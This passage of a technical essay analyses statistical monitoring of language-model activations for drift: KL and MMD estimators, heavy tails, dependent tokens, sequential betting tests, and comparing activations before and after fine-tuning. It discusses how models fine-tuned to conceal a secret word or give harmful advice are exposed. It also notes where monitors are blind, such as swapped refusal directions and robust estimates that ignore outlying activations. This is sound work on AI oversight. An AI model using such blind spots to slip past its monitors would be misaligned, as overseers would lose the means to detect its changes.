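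Massive activations can dominate the variance when a sample mixes tokens that have these spikes with ordinary tokens, as most samples do. If one token in 100 has a spike of 8,000 and every coordinate otherwise has variance 1, the spike coordinate holds over 99% of the variance in a 4,096-dimensional activation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues that massive activations add little variance because they stay roughly constant across inputs, but that is true only if we compare spike tokens with one another. Mixing the two kinds of token may explain why Chakraborty and colleagues also found almost all the variance in one direction in the middle layers of all eight models.

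Ordinary tokens look much more Gaussian. *Expected Attention* (2025) found that the hidden states entering the feed-forward networks are roughly Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. But the distribution depends on the layer. *Sliding Networks* (2026) measured *excess kurtosis*, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for heavier tails, across the entries of individual vectors in a small trained model. It was about −0.1 in the residual stream after the first block, but about 55 inside that block's feed-forward network. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) argues that residual connections preserve heavy tails, whereas dense mixing without them makes activations more Gaussian.

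Activations can be non-Gaussian even when the histogram of each coordinate is bell-shaped. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, modelled activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as mixtures of up to 32,000 Gaussian regions, each with its own centre and ten main directions of variation. Some regions covered a single word, such as "in", and others a broad theme, such as films. They chose the number of regions, so the models don't necessarily have 32,000 natural clusters, but the regions were mostly interpretable. This structure may not be visible in a single coordinate, because each coordinate adds up small contributions from many features, and such sums tend to look Gaussian.

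### Heavy tails with ordinary covariance matrices

With the linear kernel, the null value depends on the average squared leverage, and heavy tails can raise it considerably. A standard model of heavy tails is the multivariate t distribution, which multiplies a whole Gaussian vector by one random factor. The fewer its degrees of freedom ν, the heavier the tails. When γ is negligible, the leverage h of a point in d dimensions satisfies

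$$\mathbb E\,h^2=\frac{\nu-2}{\nu-4}\,d(d+2),\qquad \nu>4 .$$

The fraction is 1 in the Gaussian limit, 1.33 at ν = 10 and 3 at ν = 5. With a million activations per sample and 4,096 dimensions, the null value is about 8.4 nats for Gaussian data and about 25 nats at ν = 5. At ν = 4 or below, the average squared leverage is infinite. Individual estimates are still finite, but the null value falls more slowly than 1/m as the sample size m grows. At ν = 3 it falls roughly as 1/√m, so halving it takes about four times as much data instead of twice.

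The factor of 3 arises because the t distribution makes every coordinate extreme at the same time. Heavy tails in separate coordinates do much less harm. Suppose 4,096 independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, always with the same value. Each has a *kurtosis* (the average fourth power of its standardised value) of about 98, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The null value depends on

$$\mathbb E\,h^2-d=d^2+d(K-2),$$

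where K is the kurtosis of each feature, so it is only about 2% higher than for Gaussian data. Ordinary tokens are probably closer to this case than to the t distribution, because *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* found that activation lengths varied little in seven models. This evidence is indirect, since leverage depends on length after whitening.

Massive activations cause a different problem. Suppose that only first tokens produce spikes, that each spike has a value of 400, and that other tokens have mean 0 and variance 1 in the same coordinate. If we draw 1,000 tokens at random from documents of 1,024 tokens, the sample has a 38% chance of containing no first token. In about 23% of pairs, the reference sample contains none and the new sample at least one. A single first token raises the new sample's variance in that coordinate from 1 to about 161, which alone contributes

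$$\tfrac12(161-1-\log 161)\approx77\ \text{nats}$$

to the Gaussian KL when γ is small. If the first token is in the reference sample instead, the contribution is about 2 nats. A drift alarm with a fixed threshold could therefore go off because of one token, even though neither the model nor the traffic has changed.

A Gaussian kernel largely avoids this. The spike token resembles nothing else in either sample, so it adds one eigenvalue of about 1/1,000 to the new sample's covariance operator. At γ = 0.001, this doubles the regularised variance in one direction and adds about 0.15 nats. Under a Gaussian kernel, no point's leverage can exceed 2/γ, however far it lies from the others.

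### Fréchet distance and its critics

Researchers who evaluate image generators have summarized network activations with Gaussians for years. To compute their standard measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), they pass real and generated images through the Inception-v3 network, fit a Gaussian to each set of activations and calculate the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians.

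The activations are not Gaussian. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) plotted randomly chosen features from Inception-v3 and three other networks over 50,000 images, and none looked Gaussian. *TREND* (2021) measured an average kurtosis of 28.6 in Inception features after excluding the many zeros. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) reports that a later test of all the features together also rejected normality.

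However, TREND also found the features to be nearly independent. If they were fully independent, a kurtosis of 28.6 in each of the 2,048 features would raise the null value of an unregularised Gaussian KL by only about 1%. The more serious problem is that the Gaussian KL, like FID, uses only means and covariances, so it misses any drift that leaves both unchanged.

*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two different pentagons of points with the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance and the Gaussian KL between them are both zero. *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) compared a two-dimensional Gaussian with mixtures of four Gaussians that had the same overall mean and covariance, and the Fréchet distance was zero for every mixture. Correcting the Fréchet distance for sampling bias doesn't fix this, because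 the problem would remain even with unlimited data.

The same thing could happen in a language model. Suppose a feature is +10 or −10 on 1% of tokens, with equal probability, and 0 on the rest. After fine-tuning, it is +5 or −5 on 4% of tokens. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 in both cases, so the Gaussian KL on raw activations is zero. But the change could matter a great deal if later layers respond only to values above 8. A Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 applied to this feature gives a squared MMD of 0.00175, so MMD would detect the change with enough data.

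Vashist and colleagues also compared random subsets of real ImageNet images with the full training set of 1.2 million. The FID was 4.13 with 10,000 images, 1.37 with 30,000 and 0.85 with 50,000. They conclude that a low FID doesn't prove that a generator covers the full distribution, since a small subset of real images also scores low. The figures also illustrate a null value. Multiplying each score by its sample size gives between 41,000 and 43,000, so almost all of the measured distance is sampling error that falls as 1/n. *MIND* (2026) notes that evaluations usually use 10,000 or 50,000 samples, and a perfect generator would get quite different scores at those two sizes.

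Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, applied the Fréchet distance to language models. They trained a generator to imitate activations and compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones, taking one token per document. For Llama8B, the distance was 5.93. The distance between two sets of real activations was 2.60, so sampling error could account for a large part of the 5.93. For the smaller Llama1B, the corresponding distances were 0.53 and 0.22. Reporting the distance between real sets alongside the result is good practice. They also plotted the generated and real activations along their top two principal components, which is good practice too, because such a plot can reveal missing clusters that a comparison of means and covariances would not.

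Fréchet distance and KL divergence respond differently to scale, so not every lesson from FID carries over to KL. If a coordinate's standard deviation rises from 100 to 110, the squared Fréchet distance rises by 100, the same increase as when 10,000 coordinates each go from 1 to 1.1. The unregularised Gaussian KL rises by about 0.01 nats for a 10% increase in any coordinate's standard deviation, whatever its original scale.

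Many proposed replacements for FID use MMD. According to *What FID Hides* (2026), one of them, KID, uses a polynomial kernel of degree 3. This kernel responds to third moments as well as means and covariances, but it is unbounded, so heavy tails affect it even more than they affect the linear kernel. A Gaussian kernel avoids that problem because it is bounded.

### How one coordinate can drown out the rest

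A bounded kernel can still give a poor measurement. Suppose that 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates have standard deviation 1 and one more has standard deviation 100. That one coordinate accounts for 10,000/14,096, or about 71%, of the average squared distance between two activations. It also raises the median distance, which the median heuristic uses as the bandwidth, from about 91 to about 131.

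MMD now needs about 48,000 points per sample, up from 540, to detect a shift of one standard deviation in one of the other coordinates. The wider bandwidth reduces the squared MMD from 0.000074 to 0.000031, but most of the increase in sample size comes from the noise, which rises about 37-fold because the kernel values depend mainly on the large coordinate.

The large coordinate also makes the regularised KL less sensitive to changes in the other coordinates. At γ = 0.001, doubling the variance of one ordinary coordinate adds about 0.0011 nats without the large coordinate and about 0.0003 with it. Minh's guarantee holds in both cases, but it covers only the error in estimating the divergence, not how sensitive the divergence is to changes that matter.

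### What preprocessing discards

*Standardising* divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the last example, this cuts the large coordinate's share of the average squared distance from 71% to 0.02% and brings the required sample back to about 540 points. Both samples must use the same divisors, or standardising will erase the changes in variance that the monitor should detect. Standardising also discards the original differences in scale, so a coordinate that contains little except rounding noise counts as much as any other. It doesn't remove a dominant direction that is spread across many coordinates. It has no effect on the Gaussian KL without regularisation, which is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation applied to both samples.

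Massive activations make standardising less effective. If one token in 1,024 has a spike of 400 and the others have standard deviation 1, the coordinate's overall standard deviation is about 12.5. Dividing by it leaves the spike 32 standard deviations from zero and shrinks the other tokens' standard deviation to 0.08. The monitor therefore becomes less sensitive to changes in ordinary tokens.

Clipping works better on spikes. A limit of three standard deviations would cut the spike from 400 to about 38 and its contribution to the variance from 156 to about 1.4. It would also hide growth in the spike, such as from 400 to 800. Clipping does little to a coordinate that always varies widely, since a Gaussian exceeds three standard deviations only 0.3% of the time. When Chakraborty and colleagues clipped the five highest-variance coordinates at that limit, their ranking of models by effective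 dimension did not change. This supports their ranking, but it doesn't show that clipping would help a drift monitor.

Dropping the first token removes the most predictable spikes. Luo and colleagues left out the special token that marks the beginning of a text. If a system doesn't add this token, the first ordinary word can spike instead, as it did in Mao and colleagues' experiments. Punctuation can still cause spikes later in the text. The first token is also useful evidence. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the rest of the prompt can't affect its activation. If the same first token produces a clearly different activation, the cause must be the model or the system running it, so an operator could monitor first tokens separately.

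Another option is to rescale every activation to the same length, which is similar to what most language models already do before each block. In 4,096 dimensions this caps every entry at 64, but it discards the length. For spike tokens it also discards almost everything else, because, as Sun and colleagues show, normalisation shrinks the smaller entries so much that different spike tokens end up with nearly identical vectors.

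A robust covariance estimate gives little or no weight to points far from the centre. This protects the Gaussian KL from spikes, but those points may be the ones the operator needs to see. If the estimate uses only the most central 95% of activations, an attack that affects the most distant 5% may not change it. The mean needs a robust estimate too, since an ordinary average includes every spike.

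All of these remedies can be used with a shuffling test if the operator takes the divisors, clipping limits and bandwidth from a separate older sample or recomputes them for every shuffle. Fitting them to the reference sample alone and keeping them fixed while shuffling would treat the two samples differently and could cause false alarms.

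## Whether the guarantees survive dependent tokens and changing distributions

Hà Quang Minh's error bounds, like those for kernel relative entropy, assume that activations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Real activations violate both assumptions. Tokens in the same document have similar activations because they share a context, and the traffic changes from hour to hour.

### How activations depend on context and position

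In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the Pile, a large public text collection. They first computed the cosine similarity between each activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. If the process were *stationary*, meaning that its statistics did not depend on position, the similarity at a given distance would be the same throughout a text. Instead, it varied noticeably with position.

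They then scaled the activations to the same length and estimated their participation ratio at each position across many texts. The ratio rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. The null value of a divergence depends on the effective dimension, so that value may well be higher for tokens late in a prompt than for early ones.

In a third measurement, the preceding 500 activations explained up to 80% of the variance of the next one. Some of this would occur even if the activations were unrelated, so the figure does not imply a correlation of 0.8. Any 500 vectors span up to 500 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and would capture about 22% of the variance of a vector pointing in a random direction, or more if the variance is concentrated.

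Correlations between activations at different positions also grow with depth, according to *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), which found this in both natural language and synthetic data with a known hierarchy. Removing features that persist over long stretches of text significantly reduced these correlations, but removing a feature that does not persist did not. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that features persist longer in natural text than in shuffled text. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained some features to stay similar across neighbouring tokens, and these features captured meaning and context. A monitor for changes in topic or tone therefore probably relies on the features with the strongest dependence between tokens.

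### Effective sample size

Suppose a sample has n tokens, k from each document, and that some statistic has correlation ρ between two tokens of the same document. Each token is then correlated with k − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, the *design effect*. The sample is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. For 1,000 documents of 500 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 50.9, so 500,000 tokens carry as much information as about 9,800 independent ones.

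At this correlation, longer documents add little, because no document is worth more than 1/ρ = 10 independent tokens. If the operator keeps only 50 tokens from each document, the sample shrinks to a tenth and the Gram matrix shrinks from 2 terabytes to 20 gigabytes, but the sample is still worth about 8,500 independent tokens. One token from each of 10,000 documents is worth 10,000 independent tokens and needs only 0.8 gigabytes, so collecting more documents is much better than collecting more tokens from each.

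An operator can measure the correlation that matters for the average activation. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) subtracts a reference point from each activation, averages the inner product over pairs of tokens in the same document, and divides by the average squared length. The higher this ratio, the more accurately one could tell from a single activation which of 96 documents it came from. The same calculation gives the ρ that applies to MMD if it uses feature vectors instead of activations and takes the overall mean as the reference point.

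If activations are jointly Gaussian and tokens in a document have correlation ρ in every direction, the products averaged to estimate the covariance matrix have correlation ρ². In the example this is only 0.01, so the 500,000 tokens estimate the covariance about as precisely as 83,000 independent tokens would. But documents can also differ in their activation variances, as code and conversation probably do, and this raises the correlation between the products.

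*The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows how much the answer depends on the statistic. It used 946 documents from CoNLL-2003, a collection of labelled text, with a score for each sentence. It drew whole documents until the next one would have taken the sample past 1,000 sentences, then tested how accurately the sample could set a cutoff below which a chosen share of sentences fall. A design-effect formula predicted that the sample would be as accurate as about 217 independent sentences for a cutoff at the median and about 575 for one at the 95th percentile. Each prediction was within 8% of the measured value.

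Uneven document lengths make the loss larger, because long documents contribute more correlated pairs. The right k is roughly the document length averaged over tokens rather than over documents. In CoNLL-2003, the average document has about 15 sentences, but the average sentence is in a document of about 26.

The same design effect multiplies the null value of a divergence. In the earlier example with an effective dimension of 38, the null value was 0.07 nats for 10,000 independent activations. If the activations instead come from 100 documents of 100 tokens, with a correlation of 0.1 in the whitened products, it is about 0.8 nats. An operator who measures the null value by splitting reference data must therefore split it by document. Splitting by token would put tokens from the same document on both sides of the split and make the null value look too low.

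### Error bounds for dependent data

Minh's guarantee still holds in a weaker form if the documents are independent. We can take the same number of tokens from each document and average their feature vectors, and the products of those vectors, within the document. These averages are independent across documents and satisfy the same length limits as single tokens. The proof uses only these two properties, so the bounds hold with m as the number of documents. In the example, the 500,000 tokens get the guarantee for 1,000 independent points, although they estimate the average activation about as well as 10,000 independent points would.

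This doesn't help with one very long transcript, such as an agent's work over several days. There, a guarantee has to assume that dependence fades with distance, which mathematicians call *mixing*. Mollenhauer, Klus and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Autocovariance Operators of Stationary Processes*, use a standard version of this assumption. Let A be any event that concerns the process up to now, and B any event that concerns it from t steps ahead onwards. The process is mixing if

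$$\sup_{A,B}\big|\Pr(A\cap B)-\Pr(A)\Pr(B)\big|$$

tends to zero as t grows. Feature vectors inherit the property from the activations, with dependence that fades at least as fast.

If the kernel is bounded, the process is stationary, and dependence fades fast enough for these quantities to have a finite sum, the covariance estimate satisfies a central limit theorem. Its typical error still falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and dependence changes only the constant.

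Guarantees at a given sample size weaken more. If both the dependence and the eigenvalues of a certain covariance operator decay exponentially, Mollenhauer and colleagues prove an almost-sure rate of $(\log n)^{3/2}/\sqrt n$. The factor $(\log n)^{3/2}$ is about 28 at n = 10,000. The probability of an error above a fixed size falls as $\exp(-k\,n^{1/3})$ for some constant k, so doubling the exponent takes eight times as much data, compared with twice as much for independent draws.

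Their more general bound has explicit constants, so we can calculate how much data it requires. It splits the data into blocks long enough for dependence to fade between them. For an error of at most 0.1 in Hilbert-Schmidt norm with 95% confidence and a kernel bounded by 1, it requires at least 28,000 blocks, even with the most favourable choice of its free parameters. If dependence takes 500 tokens to fade, that is 14 million tokens, compared with about 880 draws under the bound for independent draws.

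Dimension also returns through the eigenvalues. For a Gaussian kernel on d-dimensional data, the paper's general result is that the j-th eigenvalue falls at least as fast as $\exp(-c\,j^{1/(2d)})$. At d = 4,096, the exponent grows by less than 0.2% between the first eigenvalue and the millionth. (The paper also states a much faster rate, $\exp(-c\,j\log j)$, for data in any compact set. That can't be right beyond one dimension, because for independent coordinates the eigenvalues are products of one-dimensional ones and fall more slowly.)

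The mixing assumption may also fit text poorly. If a transcript stays on one subject, the dependence between its tokens never fades completely, however far apart they are. A longer transcript then gives a better estimate of that transcript's distribution, but not of the distribution across all traffic.

### Shuffling documents and the wild bootstrap

Individual tokens are not exchangeable, so a permutation test that shuffles them loses its guarantee. The two original samples come from different documents, but each shuffled sample contains tokens from nearly all the documents. The shuffled samples are therefore too alike, which makes the difference between the original samples look unusually large.

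With a design effect of 50.9, the gap between two samples' averages has a standard deviation about seven times that of the shuffled gaps. A test of that gap at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about 78% of the time.

Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, measured this with MMD on synthetic sound and on the output of a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm whose successive draws resemble each other. The table shows how often a 5% test raised an alarm when both samples had the same distribution.

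| Samples compared | Shuffling | Wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, both samples | 4% | 2.5% |
| Independent draws against Gibbs output | 53% | 10% |
| Gibbs output, both samples | 68% | 11% |
| Sound, three sample sizes | 97–99.5% | 11–14.5% |

Shuffling whole documents restores the guarantee if the documents are independent. If they are related, for example because one customer sends thousands of requests from the same template, the operator should keep each customer's documents together and shuffle customers instead. If traffic varies from day to day, the operator should shuffle whole days, which leaves very few units. With one new day and 19 reference days, there are only 20 ways to choose which day is labeled new, so the smallest possible p-value is 5%.

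The *wild bootstrap* is an alternative for a continuous stream with no natural units. It leaves the points in place and multiplies them by random weights that change slowly along the stream.

1. Draw weights $w_1,w_2,\ldots$ from $w_t=e^{-1/\ell}w_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-e^{-2/\ell}}\,\epsilon_t$, where the $\epsilon_t$ are independent standard Gaussians. With ℓ = 20, neighbouring weights have a correlation of about 0.95.
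2. For two samples of n points each, compute
$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}w_iw_j\big[k(x_i,x_j)-k(x_i,y_j)-k(y_i,x_j)+k(y_i,y_j)\big].$$
3. Repeat with fresh weights many times and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results.

With every weight equal to 1, the formula gives the biased estimate of squared MMD. Random weights average to zero, so they remove the effect of any real difference between the distributions. Nearby points get similar weights, which preserves the dependence between them.

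Chwialkowski and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the sample grows if the process is stationary and its dependence fades fast enough. At the sample sizes they tried, the version in the table still raised two to three times as many false alarms as it should. Another version came closer on the Gibbs data, with a false-alarm rate of 5–6%. The theory covers MMD and similar averages over tuples of points, but not Log-Det divergences, so document shuffling is the better choice when documents are available.

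### Changing traffic and the choice of reference

Resampling can correct for dependence but not for a reference that mixes different conditions. Suppose that activations along one direction have mean −3 during the day and +3 at night, each with variance 1. A reference sample from all 24 hours has mean 0 and variance 10, which matches no hour of operation. The Gaussian KL of an ordinary daytime hour from this reference is 1.15 nats, although nothing has changed. If the daytime mean then drifts to −2, the KL falls to 0.90 nats. With a daytime-only reference, the same drift raises the KL from 0 to 0.5 nats.

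The reference should therefore match the new sample in whatever normally varies, such as the hour, the topic and the position in the prompt. If an operator records a group g for each activation, such as "long prompt", and its share changes from $q_g$ to $p_g$, the true KL divergence between the recorded pairs splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_g p_g\log\frac{p_g}{q_g}+\sum_g p_g\,\mathrm{KL}_g .$$

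The first part measures the change in the mix, and the second measures the average change within groups. If long prompts rise from 10% to 30% of traffic, the first part is 0.15 nats. The regularised KL does not split this way, but an operator can still report the two kinds of change separately.

Grouping 10,000 activations by ten positions and ten topics leaves only 100 per group, and the null value within a group can be a hundred times as high. The operator needs less data to make a single comparison against reference documents whose mix matches the new sample. The operator can also pair documents by hour and topic, then shuffle by swapping the two members of each pair at random. This test remains valid when traffic changes from hour to hour, as long as the two members of each pair have the same distribution when there is no drift.

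The age of the reference matters too. A *fixed* reference, such as the first week after an evaluation, shows how far activations have moved since a known point. But harmless changes accumulate, and eventually the monitor may raise an alarm every day. A *sliding* reference, such as yesterday's traffic, adapts as harmless changes accumulate and is suited to detecting sudden changes, but it can also adapt to harmful drift.

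Suppose that the mean along a known direction moves by 0.01 standard deviations a day and the monitor has 1,000 independent activations from each day. From one day to the next, the shift is about a fifth of the standard error of the difference in means, and the KL divergence is 0.00005 nats. After 100 days, the mean has moved a full standard deviation, and the divergence from the first day is 0.5 nats. The shift is then 22 standard errors when measured against a fixed reference from the first day, but the shift between consecutive days is still too small to detect. Summing the 100 daily divergences doesn't help, because the total is only 0.005 nats.

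A monitor can compare activations with both a sliding reference, to detect abrupt changes such as a new model version, and a fixed reference, to detect slow drift. The operator should replace the fixed reference only after rechecking the model's behaviour, because replacing it automatically would turn it into a slower sliding reference.

### Repeated checks and tests by betting

With 100 independent tests at 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Overlapping windows make the tests dependent, which lowers the probability somewhat, but it still grows with every check. The operator could run each of the 100 tests at 0.05%, but this requires at least 1,999 shuffles per test and choosing the number of checks in advance.

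Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, avoid both problems. Their test imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two distributions differ. Before each round, the method uses past data to choose a function g with values between −½ and ½ and a stake b between −½ and ½. It then takes a new observation x from the current traffic and y from the reference, and multiplies the wealth by

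$$1+b\,\big(g(x)-g(y)\big).$$

If the distributions are the same, g(x) and g(y) have the same average, so the wealth stays constant on average whatever the strategy. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the operator checks after every pair.

Suppose a feature is active in 25% of reference documents and 50% of new ones. Let g be ½ when the feature is active and −½ otherwise. The difference g(x) − g(y) is 1 with probability 0.375 and −1 with probability 0.125. With a stake of ½, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.375 log 1.5 + 0.125 log 0.5 = 0.065 per pair, so the wealth takes about 46 pairs to reach 20.

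In practice the method has to learn g. Shekhar and Ramdas do this with a kernel. After each new pair, they move g a small step towards the difference between the pair's feature vectors. The number of pairs needed to detect a change grows roughly as one over the squared MMD, so the test, like MMD, is weak at detecting changes that barely move the average feature vector. The test requires no shuffling, and its total computation grows with the square of the number of pairs.

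Ramdas (2026) shows in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* that the logarithm of the wealth can grow by at most twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence per pair, and that one procedure achieves this rate in the long run for every pair of distributions. In the example the limit is 0.068, so the simple bet was already close to it. If the reference sample is far larger than the new one, the best rate per new observation is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the reference. Here that is 0.144 nats, enough for the wealth to reach 20 after about 21 new documents. KL divergence thus determines how quickly the best test can detect drift, even though the test never estimates it.

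Ramdas's version can use a classifier that estimates the probability f(z) that z comes from the reference. The multiplier is then 4f(y)(1 − f(x)), which is 1 when both estimates are 1/2. Training can continue during the test, provided that the classifier trains on each pair only after the test has computed that pair's multiplier. The experiments used small alphabets, Gaussian data and handwritten digits, but no language-model activations. In some settings, the earlier kernel test stopped sooner.

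The guarantee holds even if the traffic changes over time, provided that, when there is no drift, the two members of each new pair are independent given the past and have the same distribution, which may depend on the past. Shekhar and Ramdas state the guarantee more broadly, for any two streams whose difference averages zero in the long run, but that condition is too weak. If the first few hundred pairs differ and all later ones match, the long-run average is zero, but the wealth may well have passed 20 already.

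Pairs of successive tokens do not meet the requirement. If the new document is about films and the reference document is about tax, the method learns the difference from the first few tokens and wins its bets on the rest, even though the traffic as a whole has not changed. Each bet should therefore use a whole document, for example by averaging g over its tokens. The average still lies between −½ and ½, so the guarantee holds.

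Each pair also needs a fresh reference document, so a fixed reference of 10,000 documents lasts for 10,000 bets. Losing bets during a long period without change can shrink the wealth and delay the alarm when a change comes. Restarting the wealth from 1 every month limits the delay, but it allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, or up to 46% over a year. Raising the threshold from 20 to 240 brings the yearly limit back to 5%. In the feature example, the alarm then takes about 84 pairs after a change instead of 46.

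## Whether a measured divergence shows that the model has changed

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm based on a valid test, and the distribution of activations has moved. The divergence between two samples of activations is a single number, so it can't be used to identify the cause. Users may be sending different inputs, the model may be computing something new from the same inputs, or the model may be producing the same outputs as before with different internal coordinates.

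### The same function in different coordinates

Suppose a network turns an input x into an activation $h=W_1x$ and then into an output $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The activation becomes Qh, but the output is still $W_2Q^{-1}QW_1x=W_2W_1x$.

If Q is a quarter turn in two dimensions and the activations are Gaussian with mean zero and variances 4 and 1, the variances after the turn are 1 and 4. The variance ratios are 4 and 1/4, so their logarithms cancel and the KL divergence is (4 + 1/4 − 2)/2 = 1.125 nats. A layer of 4,096 entries made up of 2,048 such pairs would have a divergence of 2,304 nats, although no output had changed.

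Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much the activations of a two-layer linear network can vary while the network still solves its task. In one example, they arrange the activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still performs perfectly.

Similarly, one can rotate the activations between a transformer's blocks without changing its output, by a theorem that *QuaRot* (2024) uses. This works because the normalisation step divides each vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change, and the neighbouring weight matrices can undo the rotation. *ARO* (2026) adds that the embeddings, every layer and the output head must share the same rotation. One must also fold the normalisation's scale factors into the weights first. Otherwise, according to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*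 (2026), the only rotations or reflections that generally work are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs.

This could matter to an operator because QuaRot rotates a model's activations to remove outliers before compressing the model to 4 bits. A provider that adopted it would change the activations greatly with little effect on the model's answers.

Two models trained from different random starting weights need not share coordinates, so a large divergence between their activations is almost no evidence that they behave differently. One alternative is to run both models on the same inputs and compare their separate Gram matrices. With a linear or Gaussian kernel, rotating one model's activations leaves both matrices unchanged and affects only the kernel values between the two models' activations. But this comparison can miss real changes. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) rotated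 activations without adjusting the later layers. The distances between activations stayed the same, but the later layers received different vectors, and the effect on the network's function depended on the network's state.

### When checkpoints are comparable

Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, and the later layers are already fitted to the old coordinates, so a short run is unlikely to rotate them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests this with natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description and rebuild the activation from it. Autoencoders trained on four original models were applied to fine-tuned versions of those models. For light fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models, reconstruction was barely worse and often improved. It got worse for Llama-3.3-70B, especially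 on prompts related to the fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, the old autoencoder was unusable.

An operator can run the same kind of check with any probe fitted to the old model. If the probe still works on the new version, the two versions probably share the coordinates the probe uses. If the probe fails, either the coordinates or the information may have changed.

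Long training can move activations even when performance is steady. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) uses the term "representational drift" only for this case, in which a network represents a task differently but performs it equally well. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, looked for it in 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B. For each of 169 pieces of Python grammar, he recorded the 5% of neurons that responded most. He could measure the model's prediction error for 16 of them, and it had mostly levelled off after 4% of training. The sets of neurons kept changing throughout training, and only 14% of the neurons in them at that point were still there at the end, although a simple probe could read the grammar almost perfectly throughout.

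Checkpoints close together were still fairly similar. Wilam measured each set twice with different prompts, and 16% of the neurons differed through noise alone. Late in training, 20,000 to 30,000 further steps replaced about another 30%. Those steps cover at least 84 billion tokens, far more than a typical fine-tune. The sets consist of neurons inside the feed-forward networks, so the residual stream may be either more stable or less stable.

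### Running both versions on the same prompts

The most direct way to rule out a change in the inputs is to keep them fixed. The operator stores a set of prompts, runs the old and new versions on all of them, and subtracts:

$$\delta(x)=h_{\text{new}}(x)-h_{\text{old}}(x).$$

With fixed prompts, no statistical test is needed to show that something has changed. The same model gives almost exactly the same activation on the same prompt, so a difference clearly above numerical noise on even one prompt must come from the model or the system that runs it. The remaining questions are how large the change is and whether it matters.

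Pairing also makes the average shift much easier to estimate, because most of the variation between activations comes from the prompts and cancels when the paired activations are subtracted. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured the remaining variation on 20 versions of each of their four models, each fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. On neutral prompts, the typical squared difference between the two versions on the same prompt was 9–18% of the variance between prompts. For two unrelated prompts in the same model, it is 200%, so an unpaired comparison would need roughly 11 to 23 times as many prompts for the same precision.

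The squared difference also depended on the prompts. It was 26–72% on prompts about the secret-word game, three to five times as large as on neutral prompts.

Keeping each prompt's activations before and after fine-tuning paired is important because comparing only their distributions across prompts can miss a change. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful requests, and the model's activation along one direction is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. If fine-tuning swaps the two values, the distribution across all prompts stays the same, and every divergence between the two samples is zero. But each prompt's activation has moved by 2, and the model may now refuse harmless requests instead of harmful ones.

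### What activation differences reveal

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied the fixed-prompt design to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had taught the models false facts, harmful advice, a preference for cats or a secret word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and, at a middle layer, averaged δ across the texts for each of the first five token positions. They then decoded each average into words and, separately, added it to the activations while the fine-tuned model generated text.

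Both methods often exposed the training topic. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference decoded into words such as "stocks" and "investments", although the texts had nothing to do with finance. An AI agent given these results and allowed five prompts to each pair of models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent allowed 50 prompts but not given the results.

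These models may be unusually easy cases. Every training example shared a theme, and the models seem to have overfitted by representing it all the time. When Minder and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions, whose training is much more varied, they found little or no trace of that training. When they mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, where 2 means getting the broad topic right.

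*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) improves on Minder's method by comparing outputs instead of activations. It runs both versions on fixed text and counts which words' logits (scores) rise most often. This found more relevant words than the activation differences did at every level of dilution tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part training text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used their autoencoders to describe differences in plain language, but Minder's method earned a higher average grade on three models trained on harmful advice, 3.55 against 2.67 out of 5. For a one-off comparison of two versions, an operator should therefore look at the outputs as well as the activations.

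### Why fixed prompts cannot monitor live traffic

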